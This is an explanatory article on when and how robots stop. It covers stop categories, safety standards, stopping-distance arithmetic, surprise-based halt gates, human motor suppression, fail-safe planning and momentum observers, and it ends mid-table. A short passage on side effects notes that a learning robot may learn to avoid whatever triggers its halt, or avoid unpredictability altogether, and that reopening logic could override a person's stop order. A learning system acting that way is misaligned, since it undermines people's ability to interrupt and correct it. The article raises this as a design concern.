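# When a robot should stop itself on detecting surprise, and how this relates to safely interrupting learning agents

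## What it means for a robot to stop

Engineers can build a robot that stops itself when its sensors detect something its model did not predict. For example, an arm moving through what should be free air stops when it senses a push against its wrist. This is often sensible, but it raises the questions of how large a mismatch should trigger the stop and whether standing still is safe. It also relates to the problem of how people can interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. The answers depend on what "stop" means, and roboticists use the word for several different things.

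### The loop that a stop breaks into

A robot works in a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure joint angles and forces, cameras capture images, a computer turns this data into a command, and motors carry out the command. The sensors then measure the result. OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, describes the same loop in factory robots, with signals running from the sensors to a computer and commands running back to the arm and its gripper.

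A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns measurements into commands. A programmer may write it by hand, for instance as a list of positions to visit. Often it is a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error.

Trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee across a table. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the arm and mug are, how fast they are moving, and what is in the way. The robot never has the whole state, only what its sensors measure. An *action* is one command to the motors. After each action, the training program assigns a *reward*, a number its designers chose, such as 1 when the mug reaches its coaster and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from there on if the robot keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, V(s)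 is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9 and delivery on the third action, the value is 0.9² = 0.81. If something halts the arm for two steps on the way, delivery comes on the fifth action and the value drops to 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The stop reduces the value even though the reward contains no penalty for stopping, and the worry about interrupting learning machines starts from this loss.

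A stop can act at different points in the control loop, and the closer it acts to the motors, the less it relies on the policy being right. The policy can command zero speed. A device between the policy and the motors can block the policy's commands. A switch can also cut power to the motors, which stops them regardless of what the policy computes.

### Who can stop a robot

A person can stop a robot, most obviously by pressing the red emergency button. Someone who programs a robot by moving it around also holds an enabling switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in its middle position. Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, explains that the switch has three positions because a person in trouble may let go, or may clench in panic or from an electric shock, and both must stop the robot.

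A separate safety system can also stop a robot without anyone making a decision at the time. It uses a laser scanner or a curtain of light beams to detect that someone has come close. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm's speed falls linearly from full at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one, so a person halfway between the two would slow a 0.5 m/s arm to 0.25 m/s. The arm stops if anyone is inside the protective field and returns to full speed once the warning field is clear.

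A stop can also be a *self-halt*, triggered by the robot's own monitoring rather than by a person or outside device. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work beside people, lists limits on joint speed, force at the tool, the arm's momentum and other quantities. The arm slows down or stops before it exceeds them. When the force limit trips, the arm also backs off to where it was before the force rose. A dedicated safety controller handles the stop and the ordinary controller does the backing off, so the monitoring that triggers a self-halt can be separate from the program that moves the arm.

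These limits are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the robot's model predicted. If an arm touches an unexpected object slowly and gently enough to stay well under every limit, a monitor that checks only the limits will let it continue.

### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes what the company's arms do in each category.

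| Stop category | Power to the motors | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | On during braking, off at standstill | The arm brakes along its programmed path, then loses power |
| 2 | On during braking and afterwards | The arm brakes under control, and the safety system monitors that it stays put |

The standard calls category 0 an "uncontrolled" stop, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, explains as stopping the machine by removing electrical power to its actuators. This is probably the worst of the three stops if the robot is carrying a full mug, but it needs neither working motors nor a working controller. Universal Robots uses it for faults and exceeded safety limits, when a controlled stop might itself fail.

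The effect of cutting a robot's power depends on the machine. An arm with brakes in its joints freezes, but gravity pulls down an arm without them. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, warns that an unbraked vertical axis can drop even after a safe shutdown of its compressed air. A two-legged robot may fall over.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

Stops also differ in purpose. The new edition of the first part of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, lists three stopping functions: emergency, protective and normal (International Organization for Standardization, 2025).

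An *emergency stop* is one that a person triggers by hand to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or work in progress. This definition comes from the standard ISO 13850, as given by BG RCI (2024), a German accident insurer. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so only categories 0 and 1 qualify.

A safeguard triggers a *protective stop* to keep people from injury, and the motors may stay on. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the South Korean maker Doosan Robotics, lists all three stop categories for the protective stop but only the two that cut power for the emergency stop. The safeguard can be a scanner, a light curtain, or the enabling switch, so letting go of that switch causes a protective stop, not an emergency stop.

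The *normal stop* is for routine occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* says the 2025 edition added it so that a robot can stop in the ordinary way without unintentionally releasing its load, and so that people have less reason to misuse the emergency button. On a Universal Robots arm, an emergency stop also cuts power to the tool connections, while a protective stop does not. A gripper that needs power to keep its grip would therefore drop the mug in an emergency stop but not in a protective stop.

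The 2025 edition sets a lower default reliability requirement for the emergency stop (performance level c) than for the protective stop (level d), on a scale from a to e where e is the most reliable. This is probably because the emergency stop is a backup, whereas a light curtain has to work every time somebody walks through it. Leuze points out that an emergency stop depends on a person pressing it, and so ranks below technical safeguards and changes to the design.

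*EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European edition published by CEN, excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. These clauses therefore would not apply to the mug arm in a kitchen or a café, though the law may still require a stop there. They would apply in a factory, where the arm's speed alone would put it under the stricter rules, because it moves at 500 mm/s and the new edition limits the lighter class of robot to 250 mm/s.

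The EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard only on 7 September 2026. A robot that follows it is now presumed to meet the essential safety requirements it covers. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's current arms are still certified to the 2011 edition, and it aims for certification to the new one by January 2027.

### Pausing, holding, going limp and giving up

When the mug arm comes to rest halfway across the table, its motors may still have power and be actively keeping the pose, in which case it is *holding*. The 2025 edition calls holding under the supervision of a safety system "monitored standstill". *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists this term among the additions to a vocabulary that grew from 38 defined terms to 81. The arm may instead have *gone limp*, with no power and no brakes,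 in which case the mug is falling. A third possibility is that the power is off and the brakes are locked. The arm then stays where it is, but it can't correct its pose if something pushes it.

Pausing and abandoning concern the task rather than the joints. A *paused* arm keeps the task open and can resume where it left off. A category 2 stop on a Universal Robots arm supports this, since the controller keeps the power on and retains the trajectory. An arm that *abandons the task* gives up the delivery, and may put the mug down somewhere or just wait for new instructions. It can hold its pose while it waits, so an onlooker can't tell it from a paused arm. The distinction is even less clear for a learned policy that computes each action afresh from the latest camera image. Such a policy has no stored place in the task to return to, so after a pause it continues from whatever the camera then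 shows.

Restarting is a separate choice. After a protective stop, a Universal Robots arm can resume automatically or wait for a manual reset, depending on how the installer configured it. After an emergency stop, a person must always unlock and reset it deliberately. A stop that stays in force until somebody resets it is called a latch. Automatic restart makes most sense when the sensor that triggered the stop can also confirm that the cause has gone, as a scanner can when a person walks away. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, adds that resetting any stop function must not itself create a hazard. For example, a hand that was under the arm when it stopped may still be there when it starts again. The 2025 edition addresses this kind of risk by requiring a safety-rated interlock on starting and restarting, which the previous edition did not explicitly require.

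### Stopping time and stopping distance

Now put numbers on the mug. The arm carries it at 0.5 m/s and meets something that its model did not predict. Sensing the mismatch, computing a response and getting the brakes to act take 0.1 s, and during that time the arm moves on at full speed and covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m. Then it brakes at 2.5 m/s². This takes 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 s and uses up another 0.05 m. The whole stop lasts 0.3 s and 0.10 m. In general, for speed v, reaction delay t and braking rate a:

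stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same model to predict how close a robot and a person will get before the robot comes to rest. In this model, the robot moves at constant speed during the reaction time and then brakes uniformly.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so total stopping distance grows more than in proportion to speed. At 1 m/s the mug travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.20 m while braking, three times as far in all as at 0.5 m/s. Whether the arm stops in time also depends on how far away the obstacle is when the camera detects it. If the camera detects the unexpected object 0.15 m ahead, the 0.5 m/s arm stops with 5 cm to spare. If it detects the object at 0.08 m, only 0.03 m is left when the brakes begin to act, and the arm strikes at about 0.32 m/s. The collision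 is milder than it would have been without braking, but it still happens even though the decision to halt was right and the arm carried it out as designed.

Braking harder would help, but it could spill coffee from the full mug. Under steady braking at 2.5 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts by about 14 degrees, which raises it by roughly a centimetre at the rim of a mug 8 cm across. The load therefore limits how abruptly the robot can usefully stop.

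A real arm's stopping distance depends on its speed, payload and reach. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* gives curves for its robots at about a third, two thirds and all of the maximum for each. The figures get much worse when something breaks. To allow for a single failure, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* adds 500 ms to the stopping time. For the distance, the user must assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

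Some arms use a stopping limit to set their maximum speed. The user of a Universal Robots arm can set a maximum stopping time and a maximum stopping distance, and the arm then always moves slowly enough to stay within both, even when nothing has gone wrong. With the mug arm's delay and brakes, a total stopping distance of at most 0.05 m would mean carrying the coffee at no more than about 0.31 m/s.

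Designers of workplaces use the same quantities to decide how far people must be from a robot. The principle behind ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, is that dangerous movement must have ended before any part of the body can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger. K is the speed of the approaching person, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, and T is the overall response time of the system. D_DS allows for how far somebody can reach past the device before it reacts, and Z adds further margins. According to the trade publication Drives and Controls, the designer of a new machine can either calculate T or measure it ten times and take the worst result. If the mug arm's 0.3 s is the whole of T, a walking person covers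 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m before the arm is at rest. The light curtain therefore has to stand 0.48 m plus the allowances from the arm, even though the arm needs only 10 cm to stop.

Where a robot and a person move about in the same space, the robot may also be coming closer, which adds its own 0.10 m and brings the total to 0.58 m before any margin for measurement errors. The distance shrinks when the arm slows down, so a system that recalculates it continuously wastes less room than one with a fixed zone. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with learned skills that does this by surrounding each link of its arm with a sphere that grows and shrinks with speed and is updated every 0.1 s. The monitoring added 11% to total production time compared with running without any interventions, which was still less time than the usual method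 of slowing the robot according to distance added.

The calculation is less reliable for walking robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time T depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so designers can only bound T with the worst time they have measured. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain, which adds its speed to the person's.

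All these distances assume that a sensor detects the person or object while the robot still has room to stop. A robot that halts at the first unexpected touch has no such room. The mug arm keeps pushing against whatever it has touched for its 0.10 m stopping distance, minus however much the resistance shortens it.

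## Surprise, and the argument that it should trigger a halt

The mug arm needs a measure of how unexpected a touch is in order to halt at an unexpected one. Engineers have several such measures, but none of them measures danger, which causes much of the trouble with letting surprise stop a robot.

### Measuring surprise

Suppose the full mug weighs 0.6 kg and the arm carries it at a steady speed. Nothing should push the mug forwards or backwards, so the arm's model predicts a horizontal force of 0 N at the wrist. But the force sensor reads 1.5 N. The *prediction error*, or residual, is the reading minus the prediction, here 1.5 N.

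Whether 1.5 N is a lot depends on how far the readings stray when nothing is wrong. Coffee sloshes, motors vibrate and sensors are noisy. If the errors on uneventful trips have a standard deviation σ of 0.5 N, the scaled error is

z = (reading − prediction) / σ = (1.5 − 0) / 0.5 = 3

On a shakier arm with a normal spread of 1.5 N, the same push gives z = 1, which is normal variation. A *surprise* is a prediction error that is large on this scale. Contact detectors apply this idea to motor torques, and monitors for learned policies use rougher approximations of it.

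Some predictions concern events rather than quantities. The model might give a probability of 0.98 to the gripper closing on the mug's handle and 0.02 to its closing on air. Information theory scores an outcome by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Closing on the handle scores 0.03 bits and closing on air scores 5.6 bits.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the surprisal of a reading is z²/(2 ln 2) bits plus a term that depends only on σ. For a given σ, a reading with z = 3 scores 6.5 bits more than one that matches the prediction exactly. As long as σ stays the same, a threshold on surprisal is equivalent to a threshold on the size of z. When the model's confidence varies, the two thresholds can trigger at different readings. A very vague prediction spreads its probability over many readings, so even the reading in the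 middle has a fairly high surprisal, although its z is zero.

### Novelty, uncertainty and danger

*Novelty* means that something is absent from memory, whereas surprise means that a prediction failed. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* illustrates the difference with an exotic animal at the zoo, which may be new to a visitor but is hardly surprising, and a familiar shirt in the fridge, which is surprising. A robot that sorts unfamiliar rubbish ought to expect novelty, and it could not do its job if it halted at every object missing from its training data.

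*Uncertainty* is the width of the prediction, which the robot has before the reading arrives. A robot about to lift an opaque bag might predict a weight of 10 N with a spread of 5 N. If the bag weighs 18 N, the error is 8 N, but z is only 1.6 because the spread was wide. Surprise requires a confident prediction that was wrong. Bestmann, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of Uncertainty and Surprise on Human Corticospinal Excitability*, treated the two as separate influences on people preparing a movement, and varied the uncertainty by changing how reliable an advance cue was. For a robot, uncertainty can be a reason to start slowly, before there is any error to react to.

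*Danger* is also different from surprise. A monitor that halts the robot only on surprise would do so when a draught moves a curtain behind the table, because the camera image departs sharply from the prediction, even though nobody is at risk. It would not halt a gripper closing on a person's hand if the robot's model had learned from thousands of grasps how soft objects yield. The model would correctly predict the rising force and the slowing fingers, so z would stay near zero while the gripper crushed the hand.

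Training the model only on harmless grasps might fix this, since a crushed hand would then look unusual. That helps only if hands feel different enough from the permitted objects. It also makes the monitor's safety depend on which examples the training data leaves out.

### Telling one's own movements from the world's

When the mug arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², slowing the 0.6 kg mug takes 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 N, the same reading that looked like a push when the arm was moving steadily. The robot can tell the two cases apart by checking the motion it commanded, but not from the sensor reading alone.

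The robot feeds a copy of each motor command into a model of its own body, which predicts the resulting sensor readings. Subtracting the prediction from the actual reading removes the part that the robot caused itself. During planned braking, for example, the model predicts 1.5 N and the sensor reads 1.5 N, so the difference is zero. If someone bumps the arm during the braking, the difference is the force of the bump.

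Animals seem to do much the same. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, say people can't tickle themselves because the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the touch, and descending signals turn down sensations that match the prediction. They also explain that each eye movement shifts the whole image, and that a copy of the command reaches the visual areas before the eye moves. Arm movements are harder to predict because limbs have their own dynamics. Movements in the outside world come with no motor command, so the brain has to rely on observation and on learned regularities such as gravity.

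The subtraction has two weaknesses. First, the remainder includes errors in the robot's model of itself as well as the effects of outside events. If the mug weighs 0.8 kg instead of 0.6 kg, braking takes 2.0 N and leaves 0.5 N unexplained, even though nothing has touched the arm. Second, the prediction and the reading must refer to the same moment. When the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, a mismatch of 50 ms puts it 2.5 cm from where the model expects it.

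Even a robot that could perfectly separate the changes it causes from those it doesn't would still have to decide which ones should trigger a halt, because both kinds can be surprising. *On the Globality of Motor Suppression* (Wessel and Aron, 2017) gives three examples from driving: a driver reaches for something and switches on the wipers by mistake, the power steering fails so that a correct turn of the wheel has the wrong result, and a deer jumps into the road. The first two begin with the driver's own movement, and all three may call for a change of action.

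### What surprise does to human movement

Wessel and Aron propose that all such events trigger the brain's mechanism for cancelling a movement outright. The most direct evidence comes from their experiments with unexpected sounds, in which volunteers said a letter aloud as soon as it appeared on a screen. A tone played half a second before each letter, but on a fifth of the trials a snippet of birdsong replaced it. People answered more slowly after the birdsong, although the effect shrank as the session went on.

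To find out how widely the suppression spread, the experimenters tested a resting hand that was not used in the task. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand twitch, and a smaller twitch means that the path from brain to muscle is less excitable. The twitch was smaller 150 ms after an unexpected sound than after the usual tone, but the difference was gone by 175 ms. Nobody tested earlier than 150 ms, so the suppression may have begun sooner. The resting hand also becomes less excitable when people deliberately stop themselves from speaking, so Wessel and Aron suspect a shared mechanism.

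They place the brake in a network that runs from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The timing fits this account. The brain responds differently to unexpected and expected sounds after about 50 ms, activity in the subthalamic nucleus rises after 60 to 70 ms, and the signals associated with a shift of attention start only at 250 to 300 ms. If so, the body pauses before the person has taken in what happened. The pause seems to affect more than movement. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, found that surprising sounds also disrupted what people were holding in verbal memory.

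The reflex can interrupt a movement already under way. Wessel and Aron cite an experiment by Horstmann in which a single unexpected sight interrupted continuous finger tapping in 78% of participants, after an average of 214 ms.

A more recent experiment shows that an alarm can slow a person's action even when it turns out to be irrelevant. Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026), in *Cortico-basal ganglia dynamics of global and selective response inhibition in humans*, recorded from electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus of 15 people with Parkinson's disease. The participants began to press buttons with both hands, and sometimes a second signal told them to stop both hands, stop one, or ignore the signal and carry on. All three signals produced the same early burst of braking activity. When both hands had to stop, the activity then stayed above its resting level for more than a second.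 When participants were meant to ignore the signal, the braking activity subsided and the press went ahead, but it took 809 ms instead of 673 ms, so the needless pause delayed it by roughly 136 ms.

Researchers disagree about much of the mechanism. Some of the best causal evidence comes from mice, and it is mixed. *Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior* (Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues, 2017) showed that briefly activating neurons of the nucleus was enough to interrupt licking. In *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*, Heston, Friedman and colleagues (2020) inhibited the nucleus during a surprise, and the mice no longer slowed down but still made the extra errors that surprise causes. In *The Subthalamic Nucleus Controls Action Timing under Threat*, however, exciting the nucleus made mice worse at stopping on command,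 which is hard to explain if the nucleus is a simple brake.

A second dispute is whether stopping takes one stage or two. *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* describes a two-stage model, in which any salient event triggers a brief pause of the whole body and a separate process then cancels the particular movement. Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, argue that the broad suppression is enough by itself. In their experiment, 20 people reached about 10 cm towards a target and tried to stop when it changed colour. About 200 ms after the signal, the muscle driving the arm fell silent and the opposing muscle began to brake. The arm kept gaining speed until 272 ms after the signal. In robotics terms, a person who stops mid-reach performs a controlled stop under power,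 whereas going limp would leave the arm coasting.

It isn't clear that the response to surprise is mainly a stop. *Involuntary motor responses are elicited both by rare sounds and rare pitch* reports that when people press steadily on a sensor, an unexpected sound makes the force alternately fall and rise. *A Cortical Mechanism Linking Saliency Detection and Motor Reactivity in Rhesus Monkeys* reports a brief drop in force followed by a longer corrective rise. It also isn't clear that surprise is the trigger. Wessel and Aron cite behavioural studies in which sounds slowed people because they were unexpected and not merely because they were rare. But Iacullo, Diesburg and Wessel (2020), in *Non-selective inhibition of the motor system following unexpected and expected infrequent events*, found broad motor suppression after rare events that people expected.

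### Copying the reflex in machines

The experiments do not establish that robots should freeze when surprised, even if evolution made animals do so. They show a pause that lasts a fraction of a second, often only slows the movement, and ends as soon as the event proves irrelevant. Hardly any of them measured whether the pause prevented harm. *Non-selective inhibition of inappropriate motor-tendencies during response-conflict by a fronto-subthalamic mechanism* leaves open whether this broad inhibition of movement is useful, perhaps because it allows time for finer control, or is just a side effect of inhibiting something very quickly. Wessel's *Perceptual Surprise Aides Inhibitory Motor Control* offers some evidence of a benefit. In its four experiments, an unexpected sound just after a stop signal made people better at stopping, though the signal had already given them a reason to stop.

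The body can also respond to a failed prediction without pausing. Zhang and Deng report that when a held object starts to slip, the fingers tighten within about 74 ms. A robot that copied only the pause would keep its grip force constant and drop the object. *Towards a Unified Neural Mechanism for Reactive Adaptive Behaviour* points out that someone whose arm is knocked while reaching in the dark may stop, or may correct the path of the hand.

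The argument that a pause gains time also applies to robots with slow policies. According to Zhang and Deng, a large vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 ms for one computation. Such models often commit to half a second or more of movement at once. The mug arm travels 15 cm in 300 ms, so slowing down until the next computation finishes could help a lot, though it would help little if the robot could work out a proper response in 5 ms. The biology is therefore a decent argument for a short, reversible slowdown in robots with slow policies, but it does little to settle whether a robot should stop and stay stopped.

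### The argument in five premises

The case for a gate that halts a robot on surprise has to stand on its own. Written out in full, it rests on five claims:

1. Harm shows up first as prediction error.
2. The robot can tell that error from noise in time to act on it.
3. Halting is safer than carrying on.
4. The halt can end properly, neither too early nor never.
5. The gate harms neither the robot's learning nor people's power to stop the robot.

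If all five hold, the gate prevents harm with tolerable drawbacks. Each can fail separately, so success with one is no evidence for the others. For example, an excellent detector doesn't help if the robot falls over when it halts.

The first premise is not universally true. The crushed hand is a counterexample, and so is any harm that the robot's sensors don't register, such as scratching a table with a part of the gripper that has no touch sensors. Gradual harm can also go undetected, because a model that keeps learning while a bearing wears out comes to predict the grinding.

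The more modest claim that many harms begin with a prediction error has experimental support. In *Neural Associative Skill Memories for Safer Robotics and Modeling Human Sensorimotor Repertoires*, Mahajan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict what a simulated arm should sense during two pick-and-place tasks. They locked individual joints to imitate faults. The alarm signal was the sum of the network's squared errors over all sensors. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 to 5%, the network detected 82 to 83% of the faults. A simpler baseline using scaled errors like the z above detected 74 to 82%.

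So the error signal missed more than one fault in six, even in a simulation. It also didn't always show what had gone wrong. In one trial a joint stuck and caused a collision, but the largest errors appeared in other joints and sensors. Over the whole test, the network identified the right joint in 79.5% of cases, against 41% for the baseline. Identifying the cause matters because a jammed joint and a person in the way call for different responses.

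The modest version is enough to justify a gate as one safeguard among several. It isn't enough to justify removing the laser scanner.

Telling error from noise is hard because the robot must decide quickly. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of readings fall beyond z = 3 in either direction even when nothing is wrong. At 100 independent readings a second, that causes a false alarm about every four seconds. The robot can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for several large errors in a row, but either choice tends to delay the halt, and the mug travels another 5 cm for every 0.1 s of delay.

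Whether stopping is safer depends on the situation. The mug arm that has bumped into a shelf should probably stop. But if a gripper has closed on a hand, it would be better for it to open, because holding its position would keep squeezing the hand. "Halt" in the premise therefore has to mean moving to a safe state, which may or may not be motionless.

Deciding when to end the halt is difficult because stopping changes the prediction error that triggered it. If an arm stops against an obstacle, the model may then predict a motionless arm in light contact, and the error disappears even though the obstacle is still there. A robot that resumes moving whenever the error is small would drive the arm into the obstacle again.

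The last premise concerns side effects. A halt delays the reward for delivering the mug, so a learning robot has an incentive to avoid whatever closes the gate. It might move more carefully, or it might avoid anything unpredictable. The latter is an old worry about surprise-minimising agents, which *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) describes as the problem of the dark, unchanging room. People could also become less able to stop the robot, for instance if they came to rely on the gate and stopped watching, or if the logic that reopens the gate could also undo a person's order to stop.

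### The rival: halt on predicted harm

Critics of the surprise gate can grant all of this and still object that it measures the wrong thing. If the aim is to prevent harm, the robot should stop when it predicts harm. People appear to have such a mechanism in addition to their response to surprise. In *Topographically selective motor inhibition under threat of pain*, volunteers learned to expect an electric shock to one hand or the other, depending on the cue. Muscles of the right hand became less excitable when they expected a shock to that hand, but not when they expected one to the left.

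Engineers make this idea precise with *fail-safe motion planning*. It relies on *reachability analysis*, which computes every position that a robot or a person could occupy within a given time, using limits such as top speed instead of guesses about intentions. In each planning cycle, the robot plans a short movement followed by a complete stop. It carries out the movement only if the whole sequence avoids everywhere a person could be before the robot comes to rest. Otherwise it carries out the stop it verified in the previous cycle.

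If the mug arm has a planning cycle of 0.1 s, its next movement covers 0.05 m and stopping covers another 0.10 m, which together take 0.4 s. A hand reaching at 2 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes, covers 0.80 m in that time. The arm may therefore continue if the nearest hand is more than 0.95 m away, the sum of these three distances. If a hand comes closer, the arm stops before the hand can reach it.

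This has advantages over the surprise gate. The arm ignores the curtain. It brakes for the hand while it still has room to stop before contact, however accurately its model predicts the gripper's squeeze. The safety argument works by induction. If the robot starts with an approved stop and never moves without approving another, it always has one available. The planner also checks that the stop itself is free of collisions, so it doesn't have to assume that stopping is safe in general.

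However, the guarantee depends on the planner having an accurate model of where people are, how fast they can move and how well the robot brakes. Its sets don't account for a child hidden behind the counter. The planner also needs a definition of harm. Most planners check for collisions, so they miss hot coffee running towards someone's lap unless a designer thought to include it. Detecting a prediction error doesn't require listing harms in advance. Caution also limits what the robot can do, because in a small kitchen there is nearly always a hand within 0.95 m, and a robot that must avoid all contact can never hand anyone a mug. Designers can narrow the sets by predicting where the hand will probably go, but then the arm's safety depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

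A defender of reachability can answer that limits are much easier to get right than forecasts. We can know roughly how fast an arm can move without knowing what the person intends. That seems correct, and it makes predicted harm the better trigger for collisions the robot can foresee. Surprise is more useful for checking the planner's assumptions. Suppose worn brakes slow the mug arm at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.5. Its braking distance at 0.5 m/s is 8.3 cm instead of 5 cm, so the planner allows 3.3 cm too little for every stop from that speed. The planner's own calculations wouldn't reveal this, but it would show up as a prediction error the first time the arm braked, possibly when nobody was near.

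## Detecting unexpected contact from the motors

Manufacturers already sell robot arms that stop on a prediction error. The arm's computer predicts how the joints should move given the motors' torques, and treats any difference from the actual motion as a push from outside. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, list KUKA's LBR iiwa, ABB's YuMi and the Franka Emika arm among the products that use their methods. The technique needs only joint angles, velocities and torques, without cameras or touch-sensitive skin.

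Detecting unexpected contact from the motors grew out of research on broken motors. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* treats a collision as a motor fault, because a joint that hits something moves as if its motor were delivering the wrong torque. A weak motor and a collision with a person can therefore produce the same signal.

### The momentum observer

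The obvious way to find an outside torque is to multiply the joint's inertia by its acceleration and subtract the motor torque. This magnifies small measurement errors, because most arms measure angles and the computer has to differentiate them twice to get the acceleration. If each angle reading can be off by 0.00001 radians and the readings are 1 ms apart, the calculated acceleration can be off by 40 rad/s². For a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², that is a torque error of 20 N·m, as much as a 40 N push half a metre from the joint would produce.

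A *momentum observer* needs only the velocity. (In control engineering, an observer is a program that estimates something no sensor measures directly.) Treat the mug arm as a single joint turning about a vertical axis, so that gravity plays no part. The mug is 0.5 m from the joint and moves at 0.5 m/s, so the joint's angular velocity ω is 1 rad/s. If the arm and mug together have an inertia M of 0.5 kg·m², their momentum is

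p = M·ω = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 kg·m²/s

Torque is the rate at which this momentum changes:

dp/dt = τ_known + τ_ext

Here τ_known is the motor torque minus friction, and τ_ext is the torque from outside. At a steady speed the motor cancels friction, so τ_known is zero. When the mug meets the edge of a shelf, the shelf pushes back with 10 N, so τ_ext becomes −10 N × 0.5 m = −5 N·m.

The observer keeps a predicted momentum, p_pred, and an estimate r of the outside torque. This r is the residual. The computer updates both about a thousand times a second:

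dp_pred/dt = τ_known + r

r = K·(p − p_pred)

The engineer chooses the gain K, here 50 per second. One millisecond after contact, the momentum has dropped to 0.495 while the prediction is still 0.5, so r = 50 × (−0.005) = −0.25 N·m. A millisecond later, the prediction has fallen slightly because it now includes r, but the momentum is down to 0.490 and r has reached −0.49 N·m. The residual keeps growing until it reaches −5 N·m, when the prediction falls as fast as the momentum.

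Subtracting one rate from the other and multiplying by K gives the general rule:

dr/dt = K·(τ_ext − r)

For a constant push that starts at time zero, r = τ_ext·(1 − e^(−Kt)), a response called a first-order lag. The residual reaches 63% of the true external torque in 1/K seconds, here 20 ms. The known torque cancels out, so the method doesn't depend on the policy. If the arm's controller responds to the shelf by pushing harder, the prediction includes the extra torque too, and r still tends towards −5 N·m.

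In an arm with several joints, M is a matrix that changes with the pose. Gravity adds a torque g, and the joints' motion adds a torque C·ω that includes centrifugal effects. Leaving friction out, the equation of motion is

M·(dω/dt) + C·ω + g = τ_m + τ_ext

where τ_m is the motor torque. Differentiating p = M·ω gives M·(dω/dt) + (dM/dt)·ω, and a standard property of these matrices is that dM/dt = C + Cᵀ. Substituting both,

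dp/dt = τ_m + τ_ext + Cᵀ·ω − g

The equation no longer contains the acceleration, and the computer can calculate every term on the right-hand side except τ_ext. It runs the same observer for every joint. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (Grinberg and Ding, 2025) applies the observer to a robot's leg, where undetected contact can upset the robot's balance.

The residuals also help locate the contact, because a push loads only the joints between the point of contact and the base. In one test by Haddadin and colleagues, a person blocked a moving seven-joint arm by hitting its fourth link. The residuals of joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds while those of joints 5, 6 and 7 stayed below theirs, which correctly identified the fourth link as the one hit. The arm came to rest in about 200 ms.

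### Choosing the gain

Suppose the mug arm halts when r exceeds 2 N·m in either direction. Hitting the shelf triggers the halt after 20 ms with K = 25, 10 ms with K = 50, and 1 ms with K = 500. At K = 50, the mug travels about 5 mm before the halt is triggered. But the gain also multiplies errors. If the measured velocity is wrong by 0.01 rad/s, the momentum is wrong by 0.005, which adds 0.25 N·m to the residual at K = 50. At K = 500 it adds 2.5 N·m, enough to halt the arm when nothing has touched it.

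Haddadin and colleagues simulated an arm hitting a person's head at 2 m/s and found that the gain had to be at least 500 per second for the residual to rise almost immediately. On their real arm, noise, delays and model errors limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second.

Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues measured the trade-off on a parallel robot whose three jointed legs carry one small platform (*Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, 2025). For each gain, they set the threshold at twice the largest force or torque that the observer wrongly reported during contact-free motion. The table gives the force threshold and the detection times for four contacts with a fixed pylon. A dash marks a missed contact.

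| Method | Threshold | Platform hits pylon | First link hits pylon | Second link hits pylon | Leg clamps pylon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, K = 20 | 13 N | 12 ms | 14 ms | 34 ms | 41 ms |
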